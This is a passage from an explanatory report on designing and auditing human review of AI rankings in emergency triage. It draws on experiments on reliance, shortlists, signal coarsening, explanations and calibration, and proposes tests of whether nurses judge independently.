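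The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the tree was than people with AI advice, and how often it needed a second person.

| Task | Estimated gain | Second person needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 38% |
| Judging skin lesions (20 dermatologists) | 4.7 | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 | 42% |
| Diagnosing skin cancer (109 clinicians) | 3.3 | 33% |
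| Judging whether headlines are true | 3.0 | 48% |
| Classifying colonoscopy lesions (experts) | 2.2 | 20% |
| Judging the tone of book reviews | 2.2 | 22% |
| Classifying colonoscopy lesions (non-experts) | 1.1 | 25% |
| Judging the tone of beer reviews | 0.3 | 30% |

The tree did better on all ten, but its gains for headlines, beer reviews, the smaller skin study and the less experienced colonoscopists could be due to chance. The researchers calculated the tree's results by pairing judgments that people had already made without AI, rather than testing it on live decisions. Some of the gain must come from the second person, whom the people with AI advice didn't have. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of staff time.

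The tree was also about 12 points less accurate than AI advice when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital would have to check whether the extra errors affected many urgent patients, since the tree can leave an urgent patient waiting if the first nurse and the AI make the same mistake.

To use this method in triage, a hospital would first have to define disagreement, because two people rarely put 14 patients in the same order. It could ask whether each patient belongs among the next five. The nurse would leave the 84-year-old woman out of that group and the AI would include her, so a second nurse would decide, though a small department may not have one at night.

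A formula could also combine the AI's score with only the facts that the nurse is best placed to judge. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, applied this idea to about 3,400 scientific papers. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, and a fitted model predicted the final review score from those assessments and human reviewers' assessments of a few of the same aspects. The fitted model performed about as well with 20–30% of the human information as with full human review. In triage, the nurse could rate how ill each patient looks before seeing any ranking, and a formula could add that rating to the AI's score, which would move the man with blue lips up the ranking even though the AI has no data on his lips.

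### Which cases to automate and which to assist

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked which cases a person should see. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true or false. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could look things up online.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have gotten by always following the AI. They did better than the AI when its estimate was uncertain, and were right 62% of the time when that estimate was 50%. But they would have done better by following the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

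The participants gave the AI's estimate too little weight even though they saw it together with the statement, so people can discount an AI without committing to an answer first. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this discounting mainly to overconfidence. They estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. In the earlier experiment, radiologists discounted the AI because they distrusted it, and they were not overconfident. If nurses resemble the radiologists, showing them the AI's track record should help more than showing them their own mistakes.

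People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. This only slightly reduced the quality of their own information, but a triage nurse who stops looking at patients could miss something that no search engine would reveal.

In a second stage, the economists tested several ways of dividing the work.

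| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide every case with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |

Showing people the AI's estimates helped when they had to decide every case. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing its estimates for the rest made no detectable difference. An ideal formula for combining the AI's estimates with people's own reported probabilities would have reached 75.3%, so there was little left to gain from combining the two.

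With a better AI, human decisions may add little accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web search, judged 86.4% of a sample of these statements correctly. The economists calculate that people should still decide 13.9% of cases, but that this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the AI's estimates and decided every case.

A hospital couldn't use the same cutoffs, because the experiment treated both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing an urgent patient is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a patient with a 10% chance of being urgent needs attention, even though the AI is fairly confident that they aren't urgent. Full automation would also leave the man with blue lips in thirteenth place. A safer version, which the experiment did not test, would let the AI move patients up automatically when its estimate is very high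 but require a nurse to look at everyone it ranks low.

### Where the rule-based ranking could go

No experiment appears to have tested when to show a rule-based ranking relative to an AI ranking, so the arrangements below are proposals. The most promising one shows the rule-based list first and the AI ranking afterward. This suits ESI because the nurse already has to assess each patient and record a level, so making a first judgment before seeing the AI ranking takes no extra time. The nurse would put the woman at level 3, see her in ninth place, and only then learn that the AI ranks her second.

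But an ESI level doesn't capture everything the nurse thinks. The nurse in the example would have put the woman eighth, although she is ninth because her place depends only on her ESI level and arrival time. Before showing the AI ranking, the system could ask whether any patient should move up or down. The answer would record the nurse's own view of the order, unless the nurse clicks past the question.

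People who see a fixed reference first don't always keep to it. In Hussain and colleagues' cancer experiment, physicians first chose a treatment using only the trial results, and many still switched once they saw the model's prediction. No group saw the model first, so we can't tell whether the order made a difference. In some rounds of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people saw one AI's forecast after making their own and could type a code to reveal the other AI's. Because they chose whether to reveal it, those rounds can't show the effect of withholding a ranking either.

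Showing the rule-based score first works less well for software flaws. A CVSS score usually exists before the team's own analyst looks at the flaw, so it would anchor the analyst's judgment instead of recording it. A team that wants an independent opinion would have to withhold both the CVSS and EPSS scores.

If the AI ranking comes first, the rule-based list could appear as a check when the nurse is about to confirm the order, showing that the woman is ahead of four level-2 patients. This might catch some odd AI rankings, but the nurse has already read the charts with the AI's order in mind. If both rankings appear at once, the nurse sees where they differ but has no recorded opinion of their own to compare with either.

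If the nurse never sees the AI ranking, the rule-based list could replace the second nurse in settling disagreements. It would be free and always available, but it would often agree with the first nurse because that nurse's assessment determines the ESI level. In the example with 100 patients, if the list were right 70% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the nurse's and the AI's, the total would be 82.6 correct answers. If the list always repeated the nurse's answer, the total would be 70, the same as without the AI.

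The rules may be more useful for choosing which disagreements need a second nurse. The woman's case would need one because the AI puts her ahead of patients with a more urgent ESI level. If the AI only reordered patients within level 3, the hospital could accept its ranking without a second nurse.

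## What the screen should show: order, score, shortlist or explanation

The AI ranking shows the nurse the order of the model's estimates but not the estimates. The software could instead show the estimates, group them into broad bands, name only the top few patients, or mark only the patients on whom the two rankings differ. The table shows what the nurse would learn about two patients from each display, assuming the AI's estimate for the man with blue lips is 2%.

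| Display | The 84-year-old woman | The man with blue lips | What the nurse may skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 2nd of 14 | 13th of 14 | The bottom of the list on a busy shift |
| Numerical score | 50% | 2% | Patients with low scores |
| Broad bands | High | Low | The whole low band |
| Shortlist of two | On the list | Not shown | The other 12 patients |
| Mark on disagreements | Marked | Not marked | Everyone without a mark |

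None of these displays would send the nurse to the man, because the model has no data about his lips. The displays differ in how easily the nurse could miss him.

### Cases that nobody opens

A full order keeps every patient on the screen, but it doesn't show how far apart their estimates are. The patient in third place could have an estimate of 49% or 12%, and the woman would be second either way. The order also encourages the nurse to start at the top, and people often don't get to the bottom of a list.

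*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares language models with people who chose from a list of 48 songs. Even when the order was random and nobody could see other people's choices, a song's position affected how often people picked it. The paper suggests that people don't have the patience to explore all 48. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found a similar pattern on a platform for short-term work, where users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the 16th recommendation than the first. That platform did not randomize the order, so part of the drop may be because the lower recommendations were worse.

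A nurse has a duty to every patient in the room, and a list of 14 is much shorter than the one facing someone choosing songs, so the nurse's attention should drop less. But the nurse also has less time.

If opening a chart takes effort, the display influences which charts the nurse opens. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a reviewer who must spend effort to look into a case. In this model, the best advice focuses on whether the reviewer should look and leaves out finer distinctions that wouldn't change that choice. It can even group cases the AI alone would act on with cases it would leave. For example, if the hospital acts on any patient above 5% risk, patients at 4% and 8% could both be labelled "open the chart", because a quick look could change the decision for either.

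Marking the patients whom the two lists rank differently reveals the least about the AI's answer. If the mark reads only "check" and doesn't show which list ranks the woman higher, the nurse has to read her chart to find out what is unusual. This would suit a nurse who can examine only a few patients closely. However, both lists put the man thirteenth, so he gets no mark, and the nurse may conclude that he can wait. No experiment appears to have tested this display. The film review experiment suggests one danger, because disagreement there made people reject the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. The mark would therefore have to prompt the nurse to examine the patient before changing the ranking.

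### Choosing from a shortlist

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias analyze shortlists mathematically in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*. An algorithm ranks n items and passes its top k to a person, who picks one. The choice counts as a success only if it is the best item. If k is 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if k is n, the person does.

Both the algorithm and the person rank the items with errors. The main version of the model makes an order less likely the more pairs it gets the wrong way round:

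**probability of an order is proportional to e^(−φ × number of wrong pairs)**

The number φ measures accuracy. A higher φ makes wrong pairs rarer.

Suppose one bed is free and three patients are waiting. A is the most urgent, followed by B and then C. If φ is 0.69, each wrong pair halves an order's probability, which gives these chances:

| Order | Wrong pairs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8 in 21 |
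| A, C, B | 1 | 4 in 21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 in 21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 in 21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 in 21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 in 21 |

A nurse or an AI with this accuracy puts A first 12 times in 21, or 57% of the time.

Now the AI shows the nurse its top two without saying which it prefers, and the nurse ranks the patients independently with the same accuracy. The shortlist is A and B 12 times in 21, and A and C 6 times in 21. The other 3 times it leaves A out, and the nurse can't choose correctly. The nurse puts A above B 14 times in 21 and above C 16 times in 21, so the chance that A gets the bed is

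**(12/21 × 14/21) + (6/21 × 16/21) = 264/441, or 60%**

The shortlist therefore beats both the nurse alone and the AI alone. In 88 of the 441 equally likely combinations, the AI puts A second and the nurse corrects it. In 76, the AI puts A first and the nurse picks someone else. When the shortlist is A and B, there are 56 corrections and 56 new mistakes. The whole gain over the AI alone comes from the shortlist of A and C, with 32 corrections and 20 new mistakes. In that shortlist, the AI has removed B, the patient the nurse most often confuses with A.

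Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two always helps in this model if both rankers are equally accurate and independent, however many patients there are. They pair each correction with a new mistake by swapping A with whichever patient the AI had put first. With only two on the shortlist, the swap fixes exactly one wrongly ordered pair in the AI's order and adds at least one to the nurse's order. The mistake is therefore never more likely than its paired correction, and is sometimes less likely.

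*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an algorithm that ranks by the wrong criteria. In its example, Alice is choosing among three driving routes and mistakes her second-best for her best 10% of the time. If a map app with different priorities offers only her best and worst routes, she always chooses correctly. An app that shared her preferences would offer her best two, and she would still be wrong 10% of the time. So an AI can be more useful if its mistakes differ from the nurse's, as long as it keeps the right answer on the shortlist.

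### When the shortlist anchors the reviewer

The model represents anchoring by making the nurse's order depend on its distance from both the true order and the AI's order. At an anchoring strength of 0, only the true order matters. At 1, the nurse treats the AI's order as the true one and reproduces it with random errors. The table applies the model to the three patients.

| Anchoring strength | Chance that A gets the bed |
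|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| AI alone | 57.1% |

When anchoring is at full strength, the nurse picks the AI's first choice 14 times in 21 and its second choice 7 times in 21, whichever patients they are, so the nurse's picks add no information. Picking the second choice does more harm than good, because A is the AI's first choice twice as often as its second. Donahue and colleagues prove that, for any shortlist of more than one item, a fully anchored person and the algorithm together do worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is.

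A nurse who always copied the AI's first choice would be right 57% of the time, the same as the AI. The result doesn't apply to that nurse, because it depends on the nurse copying imperfectly. In this example, even an anchoring strength of 0.25 cancels the benefit of the shortlist. The paper's simulations with five items show that some benefit can remain if the anchoring is weak or the shortlist is short.

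A difference in accuracy can also cancel the benefit. If the AI put A first 64% of the time and the nurse 57%, an unanchored nurse choosing from the AI's top two would be right 62% of the time, less often than the AI alone. With three items, adding the person improves on a more accurate AI only if the two are almost equally accurate. A more accurate person has more to gain, even from a noticeably worse algorithm.

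The model assumes that only the best item matters, that both rankers make the same kind of error, and that the person can't pick anything outside the shortlist. A real nurse could still go to the man with blue lips if he weren't on the shortlist, but the list would give no reason to. The paper doesn't test this theoretical model on people. Its case for a shortlist is strongest when a nurse has already looked at everyone and must decide who gets the next bed. The software should then show the two names in order of arrival, because the AI's order could anchor the nurse's choice.

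### Scores, yes-or-no signals and bands

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) compared showing people an AI's score with showing them a yes-or-no signal, which contains less information. The participants were 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years in the field. They decided whether to approve real past loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Each specialist worked through ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. One condition showed the application alone, and another added an AI's estimate from 0 to 100 of the chance of repayment. The other three replaced the estimate with a message on whether it was above a cut-off, which was 30, 50 or 70 depending on the condition.

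| AI signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The signal with a cut-off of 50 beat the score by 4 points and no AI by 6. The difference between the score and no AI could be due to chance. Specialists also took about 3 seconds (7%) less to decide on each application with this signal than with the score.

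A less informative signal can help because people combine the score badly with their own opinion. Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, and the AI has already used everything the specialist knows. The specialist thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, and the AI's score is 60%. The right decision is to rely on the score and approve the loan. But if the specialist treats the two opinions as independent, the combined odds of repayment are 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, or a 39% chance, and the specialist refuses the loan.

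Now the screen shows only that the score is above 50. If 80% of applicants with this message repay, their odds of repayment are 4 to 1. The specialist's combined odds are then 0.43 × 4 = 1.7, or a 63% chance of repayment, so they approve the applicant. Because the message groups weak recommendations with strong ones, the specialist follows a weak one they would otherwise have rejected.

The same grouping can also cause mistakes. If the specialist's own estimate is 15% and the AI's score is 90%, seeing the score would raise the specialist's estimate to 61%, enough to approve. The vaguer message would raise it only to 41%, so the specialist would refuse. Whether the message helps overall depends on how many cases fall into each group, and in the loan experiment it helped.

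Before the experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong set the cut-off at the AI score above which someone who knew only that score should approve the loan. This was 50, because a wrong approval and a wrong refusal were equally bad. They prove that a cut-off chosen this way is close to the best one if moving it slightly would hardly change who follows the signal, and if the people who follow it hold opinions typical of the whole group. The other two cut-offs led to bad recommendations. With a cut-off of 70, for example, the message "below" applied to applicants who scored 60 and deserved a loan.

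In triage, the matching cut-off is the threshold at which the nurse should act. A threshold of 5% might put most patients in the waiting room above it, and the nurse would still have to decide who goes first. A yes-or-no signal is more suitable for decisions such as whether to call a doctor now than for ordering a queue. No experiment appears to have tested a cut-off this low with nurses.

The experiment also favored a signal that made people follow the AI. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and the specialists had no information it lacked, so they would have done best by always following it. A nurse who can see a patient's blue lips has information the AI lacks, and a signal that made the nurse follow the AI more often could make the nurse less accurate.

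Hiding detail neither helped nor hurt in an experiment where people did know things the AI didn't. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced the AI's exact estimates in their fact-checking task with three values. Participants saw 24% for every statement that the AI put below 40%, 57% for those between 40% and 68%, and 81% for the rest. They were right 72.5% of the time with three values and 72.3% with exact estimates, and they spent about the same time per statement.

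The fact-checkers were members of the public who could search online, while the loan specialists were professionals working from a form. The three bands also still showed how likely a statement was to be true, whereas the loan signal showed only whether the applicant was above or below a cutoff. Triage has features of both experiments, so a hospital would need to test bands before relying on them to improve decisions.

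One signal may not suit every reviewer. In the loan experiment, men gained nearly four times as much from the AI as women did, and less experienced specialists gained more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that fitting the signal to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points. Their registered follow-up experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), is designed to test signals chosen this way. Letting specialists choose their own signal may work less well. Given the choice, only 45 of the 149 chose a yes-or-no signal, and many wanted a cut-off above 50.

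### Explanations a reviewer can check

An explanation could help the nurse catch the AI's mistakes, or it could just make the AI's answers more persuasive. Confident people gave up correct answers far more often after a discussion with an AI assistant than after a one-line hint, but that assistant was arguing for an answer, whereas a list of the facts behind a ranking gives the nurse something to check.

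In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to improve the decision. They noticed when the factors seemed to contradict each other or didn't fit the case. They rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones.

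The algorithm was already very accurate, so the improvement came from a few corrections, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often did worse. Lu's account gives no figures for these effects.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. This makes sense if an explanation is useful mainly because evaluators can check it against the facts. If so, it may do little for a nurse who has only a minute to decide and little information in the patient's chart.

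Suppose the screen lists the woman's age and a high blood lactate, which can be a sign of severe illness, as the reasons she is ranked second. If nobody has taken her blood yet, the nurse can see that the result belongs to another patient. An explanation of only "high risk of deterioration" would restate the ranking and give the nurse nothing to check.

A list of the main factors would not show what data the model lacks. For the man with blue lips, the screen might correctly list a normal heart rate and a minor complaint. The line "This ranking does not use the patient's appearance" would be more useful. Demand planners made better forecasts when they could see which inputs the algorithm used, but nobody appears to have tested a line like this on nurses.

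### Stated confidence

A percentage also shows the nurse the AI's confidence, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to need intensive care. Even then, people may use it badly because they are overconfident in their own judgment. In the fact-checking experiment, people were wrong about 16% of the statements they were certain were true and 29% of those they were certain were false.

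*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether seeing an AI's confidence changes how people judge probabilities on their own. Its 300 participants learned to recognize blasts, a type of immature blood cell, from images. They first gave a probability for each image and then saw the right answer. Next they judged more images with an AI's predictions, and finally they judged images without answers or predictions. In the middle stage, one group saw only the AI's category for each image, another saw probabilities from an AI that was too cautious, and the third saw those same probabilities after the researchers had corrected them.

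As the title indicates, people's own calibration improved with the miscalibrated AI, possibly because its cautious figures offset their overconfidence. The result concerns what people had learned by the time the AI was gone, so it doesn't show how closely a nurse would follow a cautious score still on the screen.

This evidence isn't enough to justify a hospital misstating the AI's confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky consider the opposite distortion, exaggerating the AI's estimates to make people follow them more, and warn that any benefit may wear off once people learn the numbers are wrong. A nurse who discovers that "50%" really means 35% may also stop believing the numbers that are right.

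### Trust signals for security alerts

Security software often shows a confidence score with each alert, and an analyst decides whether to escalate the alert for investigation or close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose replacing that score with a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation that considers how serious a missed attack would be. They report very large gains, but they tested each display with a fixed rule simulating the analyst.

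With a plain label, the simulated analyst escalated every alert the model rated at least 50% likely to be an attack. With uncorrected confidence scores, it escalated only those rated at least 70%. With the proposed display, it followed the recommendation to escalate anything above 9.1%. That threshold is 1 ÷ 11, because Chowdhury and Tanvir counted a missed attack as 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the results for the simpler of their two models on a public dataset of network traffic.

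| Simulated display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Uncorrected confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Proposed display | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

Most of this improvement must come from lowering the threshold from 50% or 70% to 9.1%, which would catch more attacks even if no human saw the display. The uncertainty label could not have contributed. It made the simulated analyst escalate alerts between 45% and 55% even if they fell below the threshold, but with a threshold of 9.1%, all of those would be escalated anyway.

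The simulation supports choosing a threshold that reflects the costs. It provides no evidence that analysts would follow the recommendation, or that they would raise their own threshold to 70% after seeing a raw score. Real analysts might start ignoring recommendations after thousands of false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to compare the three displays in a study of 25 students and 15 practitioners.

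### Naming the source and stating its accuracy

The label on a ranking can change how much influence it has, but the effect is hard to predict. People relied more on an estimate of weight when it came from an algorithm than when the same estimate came from other people, while film reviewers treated a second opinion the same whether it came from a person or an AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that customers followed investment advice from a human adviser working with an AI more than advice from an AI alone. A ranking labelled "AI, checked by the charge nurse" may therefore have more influence than one labelled "AI", which would be a problem if the nurse had only clicked "accept".

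Nobody appears to have compared the labels "AI" and "rules" on the same triage ranking. The hospital should still label each ranking as AI or rule-based, because nurses can't tell what information a ranking leaves out without knowing how the software produced it.

Stating how accurate the AI is could correct unjustified distrust, but it could also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how people put in less effort as an AI improves, so that a better AI can lead to worse decisions overall. He tested the model's predictions by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, he found that more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%. In their own experiment, people who saw the AI's estimates put in only about 10% less effort than people who didn't.

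The nurse also learns little about any one patient from a single figure such as "90% accurate". The nurse could do more with "misses 5 of every 100 urgent patients, mostly people over 80", and check patients over 80 more carefully. This wording is a proposal, and it would be useful only if the hospital had measured the figures on its own patients.

### Arranging the two lists

If both rankings are on the screen, their order may affect how much weight people give the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with an AI's summary of a product and reviews by other customers. The summary influenced people's opinions more when they saw it before the reviews, but the reviews had the same influence in either position. If nurses react similarly, putting the rule-based list first would reduce the AI's influence without increasing the influence of the rules.

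The loan experiment gives some reason for doubt. Dreyfuss and Hoong showed specialists the AI's signal before the application in a random 10% of cases, and this had no systematic effect on their decisions. Shoppers forming a general impression of a product may be easier to influence than professionals reading an application. Neither experiment showed two rankings side by side, where people can look back and forth between them.

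A side-by-side layout keeps disagreements visible, unlike a merged list, but finding the differences between two columns of 14 names takes time. The software could instead show one list, sorted by ESI level and arrival time, and mark the few patients whom the AI would move far up or down. This keeps the rules as the starting point and lets nurses open the AI's full order with one click, though some will never open it.

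### Tested and untested choices

The table first lists the choices that researchers have tested on people, then those that rest on theory, simulation or inference. None of the tests used a triage queue with both an AI ranking and a rule-based one.

| Choice | Likely effect on the AI's weight | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no signal at the right cut-off, instead of a score | Higher | Moderate: one randomized experiment with 149 loan specialists |
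| Three bands instead of exact estimates | Little change | Moderate: one large fact-checking experiment with the public |
| Main factors behind each answer | Lower when the factors don't fit the case | Moderate: field experiments in lending |
| Label naming a person and an AI together | Higher than for an AI alone | Limited: one field experiment with bank customers |
| AI's answer placed first | Higher, or no change | Mixed: a shopping experiment and the loan experiment |
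| More precise or more accurate AI | Higher, with less effort from the reviewer | Limited: experiments on recruiting and fact-checking |
| Overly cautious probabilities | Unknown | Limited: one experiment on learning, not on following advice |
| Full order | High near the bottom, where cases go unopened | Indirect: studies of songs and job recommendations |
| Shortlist of two | Complete for everyone left out | Theory only |
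| Recommendation based on the cost of errors | Unknown | Simulated analysts only |
| Mark only where the lists disagree | Lower for marked patients, higher for the rest | Untested |
| Two lists side by side, instead of one merged list | Probably lower where they differ | Untested |
| Statement of what the model has no data on | Lower when the reviewer can see the missing fact | Untested in triage; supported by forecasting |

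## Testing whether reviewers judge independently in real use

A hospital can check in four ways whether its nurses still judge patients for themselves. It can have them place some patients without the AI ranking, give them cases where it knows the ranking is wrong, randomly vary what the screen shows, and review whether their changes to the ranking were right. Placing patients without the AI should come first, because the other results are hard to interpret until the hospital knows what its nurses do unaided.

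### A blind sample

For, say, one patient in 20, the software could hide the AI ranking until the nurse has recorded a place for that patient, then show it and let the nurse revise. The hospital would then have the nurse's first answer, which its ordinary log lacks and which it needs to calculate measures such as the weight of advice. If nurses put patients like the 84-year-old woman eighth on average when the ranking is hidden and third when it is shown from the start, the ranking probably caused the difference.

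Nurses who notice that the ranking is missing may look harder than usual, so the sample measures how well they can judge unaided, which may be better than how they judge on an ordinary shift. The AI may also still influence their blind answers. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a risk score in some cases may infer its patterns and apply them to the rest.

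Hiding the AI ranking only until the nurse has answered poses little risk to patients, but hiding it completely poses more. If the AI tool in the three US emergency departments caused the whole drop in critically ill patients ranked too low, hiding its ranking for 50 critically ill patients would lead nurses to rank about two more of them too low.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, show how misleading agreement can be without first answers. They applied a set of measures to four medical studies with, by their count, 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions (the groups they describe add up to 314 people). All four used the judge-advisor design, with an AI that was simulated in most of them. One of the measures is

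**influence index = final answers' agreement with the AI − first answers' agreement with the AI**

Both agreement figures are corrected for chance, so that 0 is what chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Final answers that matched the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 |
| ECGs | 79% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 0.00 |

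The X-ray and MRI readers matched the AI about equally often, but the AI noticeably influenced only the X-ray readers. The MRI readers were already about as accurate as the AI, so they would have agreed with it on most scans anyway. They changed only 6% of their answers, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer.

The 0.27 is a rough figure because it comes from seven orthopedists who each read 12 images. The index also doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones, so a hospital would need to report each kind separately.

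### Cases with a known wrong ranking

The AI's worst mistakes may be too rare to turn up in a blind sample, so the auditor has to add some deliberately. The hospital can take past patients whose outcomes it knows, give some of them a wrong rank, and ask nurses to put them in order. The test should include cases where only the AI is wrong, only the rules are wrong, and both make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are probably the hardest to catch, since people in experiments found it difficult to resist unanimous advice.

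Some nurses should see the same patients with no ranking. Suppose a ranking wrongly puts a sick patient near the bottom, and 30% of the nurses who see it leave her there. If 12% of the nurses who see no ranking also place her near the bottom, the ranking accounts for only 18 of those 30 percentage points.

Suppose the hospital trains half of its nurses in how the AI fails, and hopes that this cuts the rate at which they follow wrong rankings from 30% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of planted cases it needs in each group is

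**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket is the sum of the two groups' variances, and the last bracket is the difference to detect.

This assumes that every case is independent, as if 118 different nurses judged one each. In practice each nurse would judge several, and a nurse who follows one wrong ranking is more likely to follow the next. If each nurse judges m cases and the correlation between one nurse's answers is ρ, the hospital has to multiply the 118 by

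**1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

If each nurse reviews 10 cases and the correlation between cases reviewed by the same nurse is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each group needs about 225 cases, or 23 nurses. Many departments don't have the 46 triage nurses needed for two groups and would have to pool their results with other hospitals.

Testing one nurse is harder still, because a nurse who follows 14% of wrong rankings would catch all 20 planted errors, and so look safe, about 5% of the time.

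A hospital can't deliberately show wrong rankings for real patients, because someone might die waiting. A security team can add an artificial alert to the live queue, which takes only an analyst's time. An emergency department has no artificial patients to add, so its nurses would work through recorded cases in a separate session and would know it was a test.

A software fault once produced something like this test in live use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The fault miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and could later work out what the scores should have been.

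The highest-risk reports carried a label that made investigation the default, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

The workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They had heard the call, could still open the underlying records, and had learned the job before they had the tool. But they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled reports. We don't know how many of those they would have investigated without the label, but they investigated about 45% of reports overall, so the label may have led to some unnecessary visits.

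### Randomly varying what the screen shows

The college admissions experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, shows how to vary an AI's answer in live use without planting errors. The researchers trained two models on a selective US university's past admissions decisions, one on one year of applicants and the other on two years. The models were similarly accurate, but on a scale of 1 to 10 they scored 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants differently, by about two points on average. The software showed admissions officers one of the two scores, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

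Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, so which score the officers saw had little, if any, effect on their decisions. The effect also didn't grow consistently with the gap between the scores.

An auditor with only the university's records could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that officers were following the displayed scores. Admission rates rose steadily with those scores, presumably because officers and models valued similar things in an application.

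The effect looks less negligible beside the overall admission rate of 5.44%, since an increase of 0.42 percentage points is about 8% of that rate. The experiment rules out officers simply copying the score, but at the top of the interval, a lucky draw could still have improved an applicant's chances by about 20%.

The comparison also can't show what would have happened without scores, because every applicant had one. If the scores made officers stricter with everybody, or led them to skim the essays, this would have affected both groups equally, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The officers may even have relied heavily on the scores while ignoring gaps of a point or two.

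A hospital could copy the design by training two versions of its AI on different years, checking that they are equally accurate, and showing nurses one at random. If one version ranks the woman second and the other ranks her fifth, nurses who judge independently should put patients like her in about the same place under both. Each patient's rank depends on everyone else's, so the hospital should randomize whole shifts instead of single patients, which requires many more weeks of data.

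This check misses every error that the two versions share. Neither has data on the blue lips of the man in thirteenth place, so both would rank him low, and the comparison would show no problem even if nurses always left him there. The check is safer than planting errors, since no patient gets a ranking that the hospital knows to be worse. But if nurses do follow the ranking closely, some patients will wait longer because of a random draw.

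### Showing the score or hiding it

To measure the effect of having a ranking at all, the hospital has to hide it in some cases. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a rule-based score for people who have just been arrested. A court official decides whether each person can go home without paying or must deposit cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024) sets out the scoring rule. For the risk of a new crime, a pending charge adds 3 points, being 22 or younger adds 2, and a past misdemeanor conviction adds 1. A person with all three has 6 points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. A second fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

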